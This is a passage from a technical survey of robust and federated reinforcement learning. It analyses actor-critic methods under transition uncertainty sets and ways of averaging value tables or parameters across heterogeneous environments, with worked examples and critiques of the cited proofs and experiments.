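The worst case follows directly. For a critic V(s) = φ(s)·w, the expected next value is w·E_P[φ]. The adversary may move the average feature vector by a distance ρ, and does the most harm by moving it directly against w. The first feature is always 1 and its average cannot change, so the first weight, the bias, does not count. With w₋ for the other weights, the worst-case expectation is

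E_P₀[V] − ρ‖w₋‖,

and one sampled next state gives the unbiased target r + γV(s′) − γρ‖w₋‖. The search over next states has become a penalty on the length of the critic's weight vector.

Like the norm-ball formulas of Kumar and colleagues, this result allows negative probabilities. It is exact if every state has positive nominal probability and ρ is small enough.

The table compares the two sets on the risky action and the safe action, which always leads to the state with value 6. The metric set uses a constant feature and one other feature, equal to a tenth of the state's value, so the weight on that second feature is 10.

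| Set | Risky action | Safe action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 7.40 | 6.00 | 1.40 |
| Double sampling, ρ = 0.2 | 6.78 | 6.00 | 0.78 |
| Double sampling, ρ = 0.5 | 5.86 | 6.00 | −0.14 |
| Metric set, ρ = 0.2 | 5.40 | 4.00 | 1.40 |

Double sampling penalises actions with variable outcomes and eventually reverses the choice. The metric penalty is the same for every state and action, so it does not change the difference between the actions.

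With a linear critic, the penalty lowers every target by the same amount. This lowers the bias by γρ‖w₋‖/(1−γ) at the solution and leaves all other weights at their ordinary values. The actor only compares actions, so the shift does not affect it either, provided its own features can represent a constant. The method therefore learns the same policy as the non-robust one at any radius. This is correct for the metric set if the features represent the optimal values and the penalty formula is exact, because the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best robust one. A designer who wants different behaviour would need a different set or a nonlinear critic.

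### Robust temporal-difference learning

The critic learns by temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value estimate after every transition. In the robust version, each step does the following:

1. In state s, draw an action from the policy.
2. Draw m next states for the double-sampling set, or one for the metric set, and compute the robust target.
3. Update the weights: w ← w + (step size) × φ(s) × (target − φ(s)·w).
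4. Continue from the sampled next state, or from one of the m chosen uniformly, so that the trajectory follows the nominal model.

If the method converges, it reaches the solution of the projected robust Bellman equation, so projection can destroy the contraction here too. Zhou and colleagues prove convergence for small radii. For double sampling with two candidates, the limit on ρ is 0.026 at γ = 0.95 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. For the metric set, the limit is (1−γ)/γ times the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ], averaged over the states that the policy visits. This eigenvalue is small when features are nearly redundant. The equation for the metric set has a single solution at any radius because the penalty only shifts the bias, but their proof that the algorithm reaches this solution relies on the limit.

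Under these conditions, the expected squared error of the weights after K steps is of order 1/K, up to logarithmic factors. The value function they converge to can still differ from the true robust value by up to 1/(1−β) times the error of the best linear fit, as in Tamar and colleagues' analysis.

### The natural gradient step

An ordinary gradient step measures distance in the policy's parameters. A natural gradient step measures it by how much the action probabilities change, so it depends less on how the designer happened to parameterise the policy. For a log-linear policy, π(a|s) ∝ exp(φ(s,a)·θ), the natural step reduces to a regression. Zhou and colleagues keep the critic fixed and proceed as follows:

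1. Run the policy in the nominal environment for N steps and compute the robust target at each visited pair.
2. Fit a linear function φ(s,a)·u to these targets by stochastic gradient descent.
3. Set θ ← θ + ηu, where η is the step size.

The new policy is proportional to π(a|s)·exp(η φ(s,a)·u), the same multiplicative update as in mirror descent. If the features can represent the robust Q-function exactly, how often each state appears in the regression doesn't matter, so the method can use trajectories from the nominal model even though the worst-case model visits states with different frequencies.

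If the features are too coarse, the state frequencies matter again. In the earlier example, the policy cannot tell the good state G from the bad state B. Action 1 is better than action 2 by 1 in G and worse by 4 in B, and the nominal model spends 90% of the time in G. The regression therefore gives action 1 an advantage of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the adversary can always pick the worst of three candidates, the probability of B rises to 0.27 and action 2 becomes the better choice, but the learner still moves towards action 1.

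### The convergence terms

The theorems bound the final policy's shortfall by an optimisation term, which falls with the number of rounds T, and an error e from the critic and the actor. With step sizes that grow geometrically, the shortfall from the optimal robust return is on average at most

(1 − (1−γ)/M)^(T−1) × (initial shortfall + log A) + ( 2/(1−γ) + 2M/(1−γ)² )·e.

A is the number of actions. M is the largest ratio, over all models in the set, between the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in a state and that state's starting probability. The error is

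e = √A × [ ξ·(β·e_K + e_N) + ξβ/(1−β)·e_V + e_Q ].

The statistical errors e_K and e_N shrink as 1/√K and 1/√N as the critic and the actor get more data. The approximation errors e_V and e_Q do not shrink with more data, because they measure how badly the features represent the robust values and Q-functions. The factor ξ, which the theorem assumes is finite, converts errors on nominally visited states into errors on the states that matter under the worst-case model. In the example with G and B, the failure appears in e_Q.

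Without the approximation errors, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of ε⁻² samples, but the constants are large. For γ = 0.95 and M = 10, the first term takes about 920 rounds to fall by a factor of 100, and the bound multiplies e by 8,040, even though no return exceeds 20. The step size must also grow by a factor of at least 201 in every round, so the policy becomes almost greedy after a few updates.

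Zhou and colleagues prefer a constant step size in practice. With that choice, the bound applies to the average policy over all rounds, assumes that episodes start from the optimal policy's long-run state distribution, and requires on the order of ε⁻³ samples. A third theorem allows general functions for both critic and policy and requires on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples. It assumes a finite class of value functions and an exact least-squares fit, and it covers only double sampling, because the metric set is defined through linear features.

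### Control and robot experiments

The experiments use a robust version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that limits how far the action probabilities change in each update. The critic and the policy are neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhou and colleagues trained on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker (a two-legged robot) for 3 million steps with γ = 0.99, then changed one physical parameter at a time. They averaged the results over 30 training runs.

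As the joints became stiffer or the motors weaker, the scores of both robust versions fell more slowly than those of ordinary PPO. In the unmodified environment, the double-sampling version scored slightly lower than PPO, while the metric version scored about the same and sometimes higher. On Hopper, soft actor-critic (SAC), a non-robust method that rewards randomness in the policy, performed about as well as the robust versions when gravity changed, but its score fell more when the leg joint became stiffer. On Half-Cheetah, SAC scored above 14,000 and every PPO-based method below 3,000, so the choice of base algorithm mattered far more there than robustness did. SAC took at least five times as long to train.

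The uncertainty sets do not explain these gains well. The double-sampling runs used ρ = 1/6, which is 33 times the limit in the theory. Because the simulators are deterministic, Zhou and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.005 and 0.005 to the actions. Two candidates then differ by only 0.0033 on average in each action coordinate. Even if the value changed by 100 per unit of action, the average penalty would be about 0.06 per step, while a Hopper policy that scores 3,000 in 1,000 steps earns 3 per step. A much stiffer joint also generally leads to next states outside the set, because such small noise cannot produce them. The penalty works more like a preference for policies whose value is insensitive to small action errors. Running the same code with ρ = 0 would show how much of the gain comes from this preference and how much from averaging two samples.

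For the metric version, Zhou and colleagues apply the penalty to all network weights except the last bias, with ρ = 10⁻⁵, and acknowledge that this may not correspond to any uncertainty set. They suggest that regularising the weights improves training. But the algorithm as printed computes the penalty from the previous network, so the penalty is constant in the regression and does not regularise the weights. It lowers every target equally, by about 0.001 if the weight vector has norm 100. If the code instead lets the gradient pass through the penalty, the penalty does regularise the weights, and ordinary PPO with weight decay would be the right comparison. In either case, the measured gain is not evidence for the metric set.

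The robot task was to steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to a target up to two metres away. The robot moved forward at 15 cm per second, and the policy set its turning speed through actions between −2 and 2. The test added noise between 1 and 1.5 to every action, which pulled the robot to one side. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained double sampling and ordinary PPO with balanced noise between −0.5 and 0.5. In the other, they trained the metric version and ordinary PPO, both without noise.

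| Method | Target reached, first comparison | Target reached, second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PPO (double sampling or metric set) | 100% | 100% |
| Training with action noise | 67.5% | 13% |
| Training with randomised dynamics | 9% | 2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0% | 0% |

The differences are striking, but the evaluation used only the fastest policy saved from training for each method, so another training run could give a different ranking. The training and test noise do not overlap, so the double-sampling set does not contain the test environment. The plotted trajectories come from the simulator, and a video shows the run on the physical robot.

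### The same critic with safety constraints

A constant penalty does matter when the learner has to keep a cost below a fixed limit. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reuses the metric critic for such problems, where the policy must maximize reward while keeping its worst-case expected costs under given thresholds. The worst case for a cost is its highest value, so the penalty changes sign and enters the target as +ρ‖w₋‖.

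Ordinary constrained methods give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier and adjust the multipliers during training. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show with a two-state example that there may be no choice of multipliers that recovers the optimal value in the robust problem. Ganguly and colleagues therefore use no multipliers. Their actor reduces the largest violation while a constraint is clearly broken, and otherwise improves the main objective.

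The penalty raises every estimated cost, so the actor starts to reduce costs before the nominal cost reaches its limit. This safety margin grows with the norm of the critic's weight vector. On CartPole, the method was the only one to satisfy the constraint in the test environment, and it also earned more reward than a robust version of an earlier constrained method. An ordinary critic with a stricter threshold might do equally well, which would be easy to test. The convergence theorem shows that on the order of ε⁻² policy updates are enough in the tabular setting with an accurate robust evaluator. Ganguly and colleagues leave a guarantee with function approximation to future work.

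### Continuous states with several simulators

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, object that Zhou and colleagues' critic converges only if the uncertainty sets shrink in proportion to 1−γ. They remove this limit by having the designer give the learner K simulators, for instance of a warehouse under low, normal and peak demand. In each state, the adversary chooses weights for mixing the K transition models, and the same weights apply to all actions.

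Such a set is s-rectangular, so the best policy may have to randomise. This happens in Grand-Clément's small model, where K = 2 and the two simulators have p = 0 and p = 1.

The adversary now has its own policy, which assigns mixing weights to each state. For any fixed weights, the learner can simulate the resulting environment by drawing one of the K simulators at every step according to those weights. The data then come from the chain that the critic evaluates, so ordinary temporal-difference learning with linear features converges. Li and colleagues build their robust evaluation on this game and use that evaluation inside an approximate policy iteration for the learner.

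Evaluation and optimisation each need on the order of ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the error within ε of the features' approximation error. No method can improve on this rate, because when the K simulators are identical the problem is an ordinary non-robust one, which already needs that many samples. Memory and computation do not depend on the number of states. The results are theoretical and require a finite number of actions.

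The set protects only against mixtures of what the designer has simulated. It can also make the policy too cautious, because the adversary may choose different weights in different states. In the warehouse, the adversary can combine peak demand when stock is low with low demand when stock is high, although the real season is the same at both stock levels.

### Neural critics and generative actors

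Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, keep the standard Wasserstein, total-variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets and prove bounds for neural critics. States and actions are both continuous, and the reward function is known. The method has four parts:

1. Fit a conditional diffusion model to a fixed set of nominal transitions. It generates random next states for any state and action, and stays fixed from then on.
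2. In each round, run the current policy in the nominal environment to find out which states and actions matter.
3. At these pairs, draw next states from the diffusion model, solve the dual form, and fit the critic, a network of ReLU units.
4. Draw actions from the current policy and train a generative actor on them, giving more weight to actions with high estimated values.

In step 3, the random targets depend on the critic, so training could lower the critic's squared error just by making the targets less noisy. Huang and colleagues cancel the noise by subtracting the error of a second network fitted to the same targets. Step 4 approximates the multiplicative update without computing action probabilities and, unlike the Wasserstein policy gradient, needs no network for the derivatives of the value function.

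The diffusion model can generate many next states from one state-action pair, so more computation reduces the plug-in bias. Errors in the model remain, and the robust sets can amplify them. A Kullback–Leibler adversary can make very rare outcomes much more likely, so the worst case can change if the learned model wrongly gives even a tiny probability to extreme outcomes.

The theorems bound the critic's error, the error in the learned action distribution and the robust return of the final policy. They separate the effects of the critic's data, the transition model and the added exploration, and show how the bounds depend on each radius. They assume that the data cover the relevant states and actions and that the functions involved are smooth. The smoothness assumption replaces the general completeness assumption in Panaganti and colleagues' analysis, because sufficiently large ReLU networks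 can approximate smooth functions.

This is the strongest guarantee for neural critics among these methods, but such approximation results show only that good weights exist, and gradient training may not find them. Even smooth functions can take a lot of data to learn when they have many variables. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, and for a general function of 14 variables with two bounded derivatives, halving the squared regression error takes about 23 times as much data. The paper is theoretical, so the method's performance on control tasks is an open question.

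### Average reward

For a delivery fleet or a computer network, the natural goal is the average reward per step over a very long time. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) studies this goal in the tabular setting with contamination, total-variation and Wasserstein uncertainty sets. The robust Bellman operator was a contraction because of the discount, and the average-reward goal has no discount.

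They recover a contraction by considering only the differences between states' values, since adding the same number to every value changes nothing under average reward. If the influence of the starting state eventually fades in every model in the set under every policy, these differences shrink in a suitably constructed measure of distance. The shrinkage factor is the same for all policies, which the actor-critic proof requires because the policy keeps changing.

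With S states and A actions, the actor-critic method takes on the order of SA/ε² samples for contamination sets and (SA)²/ε² for the other two. For 500 states and 10 actions, the second bound is 5,000 times the first. Xu and colleagues present their simulations only to illustrate qualitative behaviour.

The mixing assumption limits the radius and rules out the fail state that made total-variation sets learnable with function approximation. If an adversary can send the system to a permanent fail state with probability ρ at every step, the system will eventually end up there, so every policy has a worst-case average reward of zero.

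The guarantees and the experiments mostly concern different critics:

| Method | Critic in the guarantee | Data | Samples for accuracy ε | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNAC, linear (Zhou and colleagues) | Linear, either set | Nominal simulator | ε⁻², or ε⁻³ with constant steps | None with linear critics |
| RNAC, general (Zhou and colleagues) | Finite function class, double sampling only | Nominal simulator | ε⁻⁴ | Neural PPO, outside the theorem |
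| Constrained actor-critic (Ganguly and colleagues) | None | Nominal simulator | No bound | CartPole |
| Mixture sets (Li and colleagues) | Linear | K simulators | ε⁻² | Theory only |
| Diffusion model (Huang and colleagues) | ReLU network | Recorded transitions and new nominal runs | Separate bounds for critic, model and actor | Theory only |
| Average reward (Xu and colleagues) | Table | Nominal samples | ε⁻² | Qualitative simulations |

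## Averaging value tables across several environments

So far, one learner has trained against one nominal model. Suppose instead that K learners each have their own environment, such as drones in different weather or smart devices in different homes. The states, actions and rewards are the same everywhere, but learner k's transitions follow its own kernel Pₖ. One policy has to work in all K environments. For privacy reasons, the learners cannot send their recorded transitions to a central server, but they can send their value tables. Training in which participants share what they have learned but not their data is called federated learning.

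### QAvg and PAvg

Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, propose two simple methods. The first, QAvg, repeats two steps:

1. Each learner makes E updates to its own Q-table in its own environment, Qₖ(s,a) ← (1−η) Qₖ(s,a) + η( r(s,a) + γ E_Pₖ[Vₖ] ), where Vₖ(s′) is the largest entry of Qₖ at s′ and η is the step size.
2. The server computes the mean of the K tables, and every learner continues from that mean.

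The case E = 1 shows what QAvg computes. All learners then start from the same table in every round, and the expected next value is linear in the kernel, so the mean of their K targets is

(1/K) Σₖ ( r + γ E_Pₖ[V] ) = r + γ E_P̄[V], with P̄ = (1/K) Σₖ Pₖ.

This is the ordinary Bellman update for the averaged kernel P̄. QAvg therefore finds the optimal Q-function of an averaged environment, which may differ from all the real ones. Jin and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite E if the step size decreases over time, with an error after t local steps of at most

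16γE / ((1−γ)³(t+E)).

The bound does not show that extra local steps save communication. If the learners know their kernels, as the theorem assumes, they can average after every full update (η = 1), and the error shrinks by the factor γ each time. At γ = 0.95, 104 averagings reduce an error of 20 to below 0.1. With 10 local steps between averagings (E = 10), the theorem guarantees the same reduction only after about 12 million local steps, or 1.2 million averagings. The printed step size, 2/((1−γ)(t+E)), starts above 1 unless E is at least 2/(1−γ), and the proof fails for steps that large. Starting the schedule at a later t would fix this.

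PAvg averages policies instead of value tables. Each learner takes E policy gradient steps on its own table of action probabilities, and the server averages the tables. The stated shortfall from the best average return after n steps is of order h + 1/√n, where h measures how much the learners' gradients differ. More training does not remove h. However, the proof in the supplement bounds the squared gradient norm by this amount, so it only gives a shortfall of order √h + n^(−1/4).

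### Average value and the averaged environment

Jin and colleagues want the policy with the highest average value over the K environments. This differs from maximizing value in the averaged environment, because a real learner stays in one environment for the whole episode, while the averaged environment behaves as if it switched at random between the K kernels at every step. Jin and colleagues also show that the policy with the best average value can depend on the state where episodes start, which never happens in a single Markov decision process.

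Their Lemma 1 states that, for every policy and state, the average value across the environments is at least the value in the averaged environment. QAvg would then maximise a lower bound on the average value.

The lemma fails in general, as an example with two states and one action shows. State G gives a reward of 1 and state B gives 0, with γ = 0.9.

| | Chance of moving to G from G | Chance of moving to G from B | Value of G | Value of B |
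|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 6.124 | 5.167 |
| Environment 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4.817 | 3.770 |
| Average of the two values | | | 5.471 | 4.469 |
| Averaged environment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.500 | 4.500 |

In both states, the average value is lower than the value in the averaged environment. Environment 1 raises the chance of reaching G by 0.10 in B but by only 0.05 in G, where the system spends most of its time in that environment. In environment 2, the system spends most of its time in B, where that environment's disadvantage is large. The averaged environment does not capture this link between the kernel and the states the system visits.

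The proof of the lemma wrongly replaces the average of the matrices' powers with the power of their average. This never raises the result for non-negative numbers, but it can for transition matrices. Starting from G, the averaged environment is in G after two steps with probability 0.5, while the average of this probability over the two real environments is 0.4975. If the larger deviation is in G instead of B, the inequality reverses, and the average values are 5.531 and 4.529.

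A second lemma still holds, and it bounds the difference between the average value and the value in the averaged environment by γh/(1−γ)², where h now measures how far the kernels deviate from their mean. The policy that QAvg finds is therefore within twice this bound of the best average value. In the two-state example, h is 0.4 and the bound is 36, although no value can exceed 10 and the true difference is about 0.03. The guarantee is only useful when the environments are nearly identical.

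### The effect of local steps

Between averagings, each table drifts towards the solution for its own environment. In the two-state example, learners that average after every update reach the values of the averaged environment, 5.500 and 4.500. With a constant step size of 1 and two updates between averagings (E = 2), they settle at 5.485 and 4.483. Averaging only once, at the end, gives 5.471 and 4.469. A step size that decreases towards zero removes the drift for any finite E, because the tables barely move apart between averagings.

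For a single fixed policy, averaging once at the end therefore gives the exact average value, the quantity Jin and colleagues set out to maximise. This no longer works when the learners also choose actions, because each table then gives values for the best policy in its own environment, and the average of those tables may not be the value of any single policy.

Jin and colleagues tested this on five versions of a small gridworld with a cliff, where wind of different strengths pushes the learner off course. The scores are average returns over the five versions after training. SoftPAvg represents the policy with a softmax, while ProjPAvg projects each update back onto valid probabilities.

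| Local steps E | QAvg | SoftPAvg | ProjPAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129.55 | 126.92 | 122.08 |
| 4 | 129.55 | 129.65 | 124.94 |
| 8 | 129.55 | 129.62 | 126.03 |
| 16 | 129.55 | 129.54 | 125.64 |
| No averaging until the end | 129.12 | 127.01 | 90.92 |

As the theory predicts, QAvg reaches the same result for every finite E, but more slowly when E is large. The policy methods do best at an intermediate E. Averaging Q-tables repeatedly gains only 0.3% over averaging them once at the end, so these environments may be too similar for communication to matter much. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues made the kernels increasingly different from a central one and scored the policies in the central environment. At the largest difference, QAvg lost 6% of its score on random problems and 0.2% in the gridworld, where ProjPAvg lost 14%.

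All these updates use exact transition probabilities. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) analyses the version that samples one next state for every state-action pair in each step. This version's error comes from sampling noise, which shrinks as more learners join because the server averages it out, and from drift, which does not. Let h be the largest difference between an entry of Pₖ and the same entry of P̄. For a target accuracy ε, noise dominates when K(E−1) is below a threshold of order 1/(hε(1−γ)²), and doubling K then halves the data each learner needs. Above the threshold, drift dominates, and the data requirement grows in proportion to hE regardless of the number of learners.

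Wang and colleagues also prove that this slowdown is real, not just a weakness of the analysis. For a wide range of step sizes and E > 1, the error after n steps cannot fall faster than order E/((1−γ)n). In their experiments with a fixed step size, the error first dropped quickly, then rose and levelled off. They suspect that the initial error dominates at first and the drift later, and they found that using a different step size in each phase can speed up convergence.

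### The averaged robust operator

QAvg does not protect against environments that differ from the averaged one. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, add robustness in order to transfer a policy to a new environment from which no learner has any data. They assume that the designer knows a radius ρ such that the new kernel, P_new, is within ρ of every Pₖ at every state-action pair. Each learner then puts a ball Uₖ of radius ρ around its own kernel and uses the robust Bellman operator Tₖ for that ball. The server averages the tables as in QAvg, and the learners approach the fixed point of the averaged robust operator,

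T̄Q = (1/K) Σₖ TₖQ.

This operator is itself a robust Bellman operator. Each worst case depends on only one ball, so the K minimisations do not affect each other, and the average of the minima is the minimum of the average:

(1/K) Σₖ min over Pₖ′ in Uₖ(s,a) of E_Pₖ′[V] = min over P in Ū(s,a) of E_P[V].

The averaged uncertainty set Ū(s,a) contains every mean (1/K) Σₖ Pₖ′, where each Pₖ′ is taken from the k-th ball. It is (s,a)-rectangular, so the tabular theory applies unchanged. The operator is a contraction, and acting greedily on its fixed point gives the best robust policy for Ū. Zhang and colleagues prove these properties individually, without using the averaged set.

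Since P_new lies in every ball, the adversary can pick it K times, and the mean is again P_new. The averaged set therefore contains P_new, so the robust value of any policy over this set is a lower bound on its value in the new environment.

A more obvious method is to put a single ball of radius ρ around the mean kernel P̄. For total variation and Wasserstein distances, Zhang and colleagues prove that the robust value over this ball is never higher than that of the averaged operator. This is because Ū lies inside the ball, since if each Pₖ′ is within ρ of Pₖ, then the mean of the Pₖ′ is within ρ of P̄. The same argument applies to Kullback–Leibler and chi-square balls. For contamination, the two sets are equal.

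This is the same structure as in a d-rectangular set, with the K environments as factors and a weight of 1/K on each.

If the environments are too different for the chosen radius, the averaged set may contain none of them. Suppose an action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 in one environment and 0.5 in another, and the total-variation radius is 0.1. The two balls cover 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, so the averaged set covers 0.2 to 0.4. This excludes both training environments, so the robust policy has no guarantee in either. A radius equal to the greatest distance between any two environments is always enough to include them all.

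### The maximum operator

If every ball contains P_new, each of the K worst cases is a valid lower bound, so the largest one is valid too. Zhang and colleagues therefore also study the maximum operator, which takes the maximum of the K robust updates at every state-action pair:

(T_max Q)(s,a) = max over k of (TₖQ)(s,a).

Taking a maximum does not enlarge the gap between two value tables, so this operator is also a contraction. Its fixed point is at least as high as the averaged operator's fixed point and the robust value for any single ball. It can be higher than all of them because the maximum can come from a different environment at each state-action pair.

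To compare the bounds, suppose an action in environment 1 leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In environment 2, the same action always leads to the state worth 6. Suppose also that the new environment is within a total-variation distance of 0.3 of both.

| Lower bound on the expected next value | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ball around the mean distribution | 3.9 |
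| Average of the two worst cases | 4.3 |
| Maximum of the two worst cases | 4.4 |
| Worst distribution that lies in both balls | 6.2 |

Here the maximum is only slightly better than the average, and both are far below the best possible bound, which is 6.2. That is the lowest mean among the distributions in both balls, and only those distributions can describe the new environment. Zhang and colleagues also consider the intersection of the balls, but computing it would require the learners to share their models.

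The maximum is less reliable than the average if the assumed radius is wrong. Suppose the new environment's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with a mean of 6.2, and a third learner has an environment that always leads to the state worth 10. The true distance between these two environments is 0.8, but the designer still assumes 0.3. The third learner's worst case is then 7, so the maximum exceeds the true value of 6.2, while the average of the three worst cases, 5.2, is still a valid lower bound.

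Zhang and colleagues use a short lemma to argue that higher lower bounds are better. Let f(π) be a lower bound on the value V(π) of each policy π in the new environment. The value of the policy that maximises f is then at most V(π\*) − f(π\*) below that of the best policy, π\*. A higher f therefore gives a better guarantee, but it can still lead to a worse policy. For example, if two policies have values of 10 and 9, maximising lower bounds of 5 and 4 selects the first policy, but maximising the higher bounds of 6 and 8 selects the second.

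The maximum operator also biases the estimate upward when the updates are noisy. If two environments both have a true worst-case value of 5 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 5.5. With ten environments, the largest averages almost 6. The learner then overestimates a value it is supposed to bound from below.

Zhang and colleagues correct the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo. For this to work, the estimator has to average the samples from each environment and then take the maximum of these averages. The printed version instead takes the maximum over all individual samples, so its expected value in this example is 6, the highest possible sample, rather than 5. Their convergence theorem requires the corrected version.

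### What the convergence theorem bounds

For sampled updates, Theorem 5.7 of Zhang and colleagues gives an error for the averaged method of order

1/(nK) + (E−1)ρ/n

after n steps, up to logarithms and factors of 1/(1−γ). The second term is the cost of drift, and it disappears if the learners average after every step.

The theorem bounds the error of the expected table, which can be much smaller than the error in a single run. For example, an entry that is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low has an expected error of zero, although every run is off by 2. The proof is incomplete even for the expected table, because it assumes the expected tables follow the exact updates. Those updates contain maxima and minima, and the expectation of a maximum generally differs from the maximum of the expectations.

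The factor 1/K in the first term comes from a step-size formula that contains K, so it isn't a benefit of pooling data either. Any larger number in place of K would lower the term just as well. The same term appears in their theorem for exact updates, where there is no noise to average out.

Another theorem bounds the error in an actual run with high probability. It covers norm-ball sets, for which one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate as in the work of Kumar and colleagues. The error is of order

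(E−1)ρ / ((1−γ)³n) + 1 / ((1−γ)³√(nK)),

again up to logarithms. Pooling does help here, since four times as many learners halve the second term. At γ = 0.95 with seven learners, that term falls below 20, the largest possible value for rewards between 0 and 1, after about 23,000 steps.

### Tests of averaging and maximum

The main test uses a robot that collects empty cans. Whether its battery is high or low, it can search for a can or wait for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a high reward, and a failed one drains the battery and incurs a large penalty. A search succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.9 in the seven training environments, but only 0.1 in the new one. The radius is 0.8, just large enough to cover the difference.

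Ordinary averaging, which Zhang and colleagues call proximal domain randomisation, learned to search at both battery levels. The two robust methods tended to wait. Zhang and colleagues report that their methods scored 195% higher in the new environment. They also computed each policy's robust value for uncertainty sets of different sizes around the new environment:

| Method | Test radius 0.01 | Test radius 0.05 | Test radius 0.1 |
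|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged robust operator | 134.45 | 82.05 | 55.17 |
| Maximum operator | 134.45 | 82.05 | 55.17 |
| Ordinary averaging | 53.49 | 50.70 | 47.58 |
| Earlier robust method for a single model | 53.86 | 52.41 | 50.70 |
| Optimal policy for the new environment | 148.30 | 95.35 | 67.84 |

Averaging gets the same score as the maximum at every radius, most likely because both learned the same policy. Their scores also match in a similar test on managing a computing cluster. These tables therefore do not show any benefit from the tighter bound.

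The tables don't show a benefit from combining environments either. The seven success probabilities differ by at most 0.05, so a robust learner trained in any one of the environments with the same radius of 0.8 would solve almost the same problem. The large gap to the earlier robust method must come from some other difference. For example, the earlier method may have used a smaller radius, but Zhang and colleagues do not report its radius.

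The two operators do perform differently on FrozenLake, a gridworld with slippery ice. Two training environments are close to the new one, at total-variation distances of 0.01 and 0.02, and the third is at 0.3. Over ten training runs, the maximum operator earned more reward than averaging, which gives the distant environment the same weight as the others. The maximum also did better in similar tests on CartPole and on the can-collecting robot with one misleading training environment.

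These results support the claim that taking the maximum can limit the damage from an unsuitable environment, but the maximum does not identify the environment most similar to the new one. With equal radii, it uses the highest worst-case value, which may come from a distant environment that happens to be easier. A designer who knew how far each environment was from the new one could give each its own radius, or leave out the third environment.

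On a vehicle-routing problem, both robust methods reduced the average route length to 4.01, from 4.53 with ordinary averaging. The maximum scored higher than averaging on route smoothness and stability, but by less than one standard deviation.

### FedRQ

In *Federated Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, Hwang and Hong (2025) aim for one policy that does well in the worst of the K environments and in plausible variations of them. They reuse the adjacent set from their earlier work and centre it on the averaged kernel P̄. Under this set, the adversary can send the system only to neighbours of the current state.

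The tabular algorithm, FedRQ, is QAvg with the robust target for this set. Learner k computes the target from its own kernel Pₖ and the neighbours in its own environment. FedRQ is the same as QAvg when ρ = 0.

Hwang and Hong assume that every state has the same neighbours in all K environments. For any table, the lowest value among a state's neighbours is the same for every learner, and the rest of the target is linear in the kernel, so the mean of the K local operators is exactly the robust operator for the set around P̄. For this type of set, averaging tables therefore gives the same result as a server with access to all the kernels.

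If the neighbours differ between environments, the average is less cautious than intended. Suppose that in one of ten environments a flood can send the system to a state worth 0, while in the other nine the worst neighbour is worth 6. The average of the ten minima is 5.4, but the lowest value over all neighbours is 0. At ρ = 0.2, using the average instead of 0 raises the worst-case expectation by 1.08.

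The radius also has to be large enough to include all the local environments. Each Pₖ lies in the set if

ρ ≥ 1 − Pₖ(s′|s,a) / P̄(s′|s,a)

for all states, actions and next states that are possible under P̄. In the earlier example with bad-state probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the mean is 0.3, so ρ has to be at least 0.67. The adversary can then raise the probability of the bad state to 0.77, far above anything in either environment. If a transition is possible in one environment but impossible in another for the same state and action, no ρ below 1 is enough. The shared-neighbour assumption does not rule this out, because it only requires that some action can reach each neighbour.

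For exact updates and E > 1, Hwang and Hong prove that the error of the averaged table after t steps is at most

16γ(E−1) / ((1−γ)³(t+E)).

This is nearly the same bound as for QAvg, and it requires the same correction to the step size. The bound contains neither K nor ρ, so for exact updates the guaranteed rate does not get worse as the robustness level increases. The theorem does not cover sampled transitions or the neural version of FedRQ, in which the server averages network parameters instead of tables.

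## Averaging parameters across several environments

In problems too large for value tables, learners have to exchange the parameters of their value functions or policies. Zhang and colleagues cover this case in one sentence, saying that with function approximation or robust policy gradients, the server aggregates parameters, as in the work of Jin and colleagues. They give no algorithm or theorem for it. Unless a paper is named, the derivations and small examples below are elementary calculations rather than published results.

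### Linear values

When value functions are linear, averaging the learners' weights gives exactly the average of their value functions. If learner k has Q_k = φ·w_k, the mean of the K functions is φ·w̄, where w̄ is the mean of the weights. This holds at every state-action pair, including pairs that no learner has visited.

Whether the result matches the averaged robust operator T̄ depends on how the learners obtain their weights. Suppose they all start from the same Q, and each fits its own robust targets T_kQ by least squares:

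w_k = A_k⁻¹ b_k, with A_k = E_k[φφᵀ] and b_k = E_k[φ · T_kQ].

E_k is the average over learner k's data, and A_k is the covariance matrix of its features. If all learners visit each state-action pair equally often, they share one projection Π. Because Π is linear, the mean of the K fits is ΠT̄Q, the projection of the averaged operator applied to Q. This holds only if the learners synchronise after every update, because otherwise they apply their operators to different functions.

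The result changes when the learners visit the states at different rates. In the earlier two-state example, the feature is 1 in state A and 2 in state B. If the target is 1 in both states for both learners, a learner that spends 90% of its time in A fits a weight of 0.85, and one that spends 90% of its time in B fits 0.51. The mean of these weights is 0.68, but a single fit to the pooled data gives 0.60. The targets are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the averaging.

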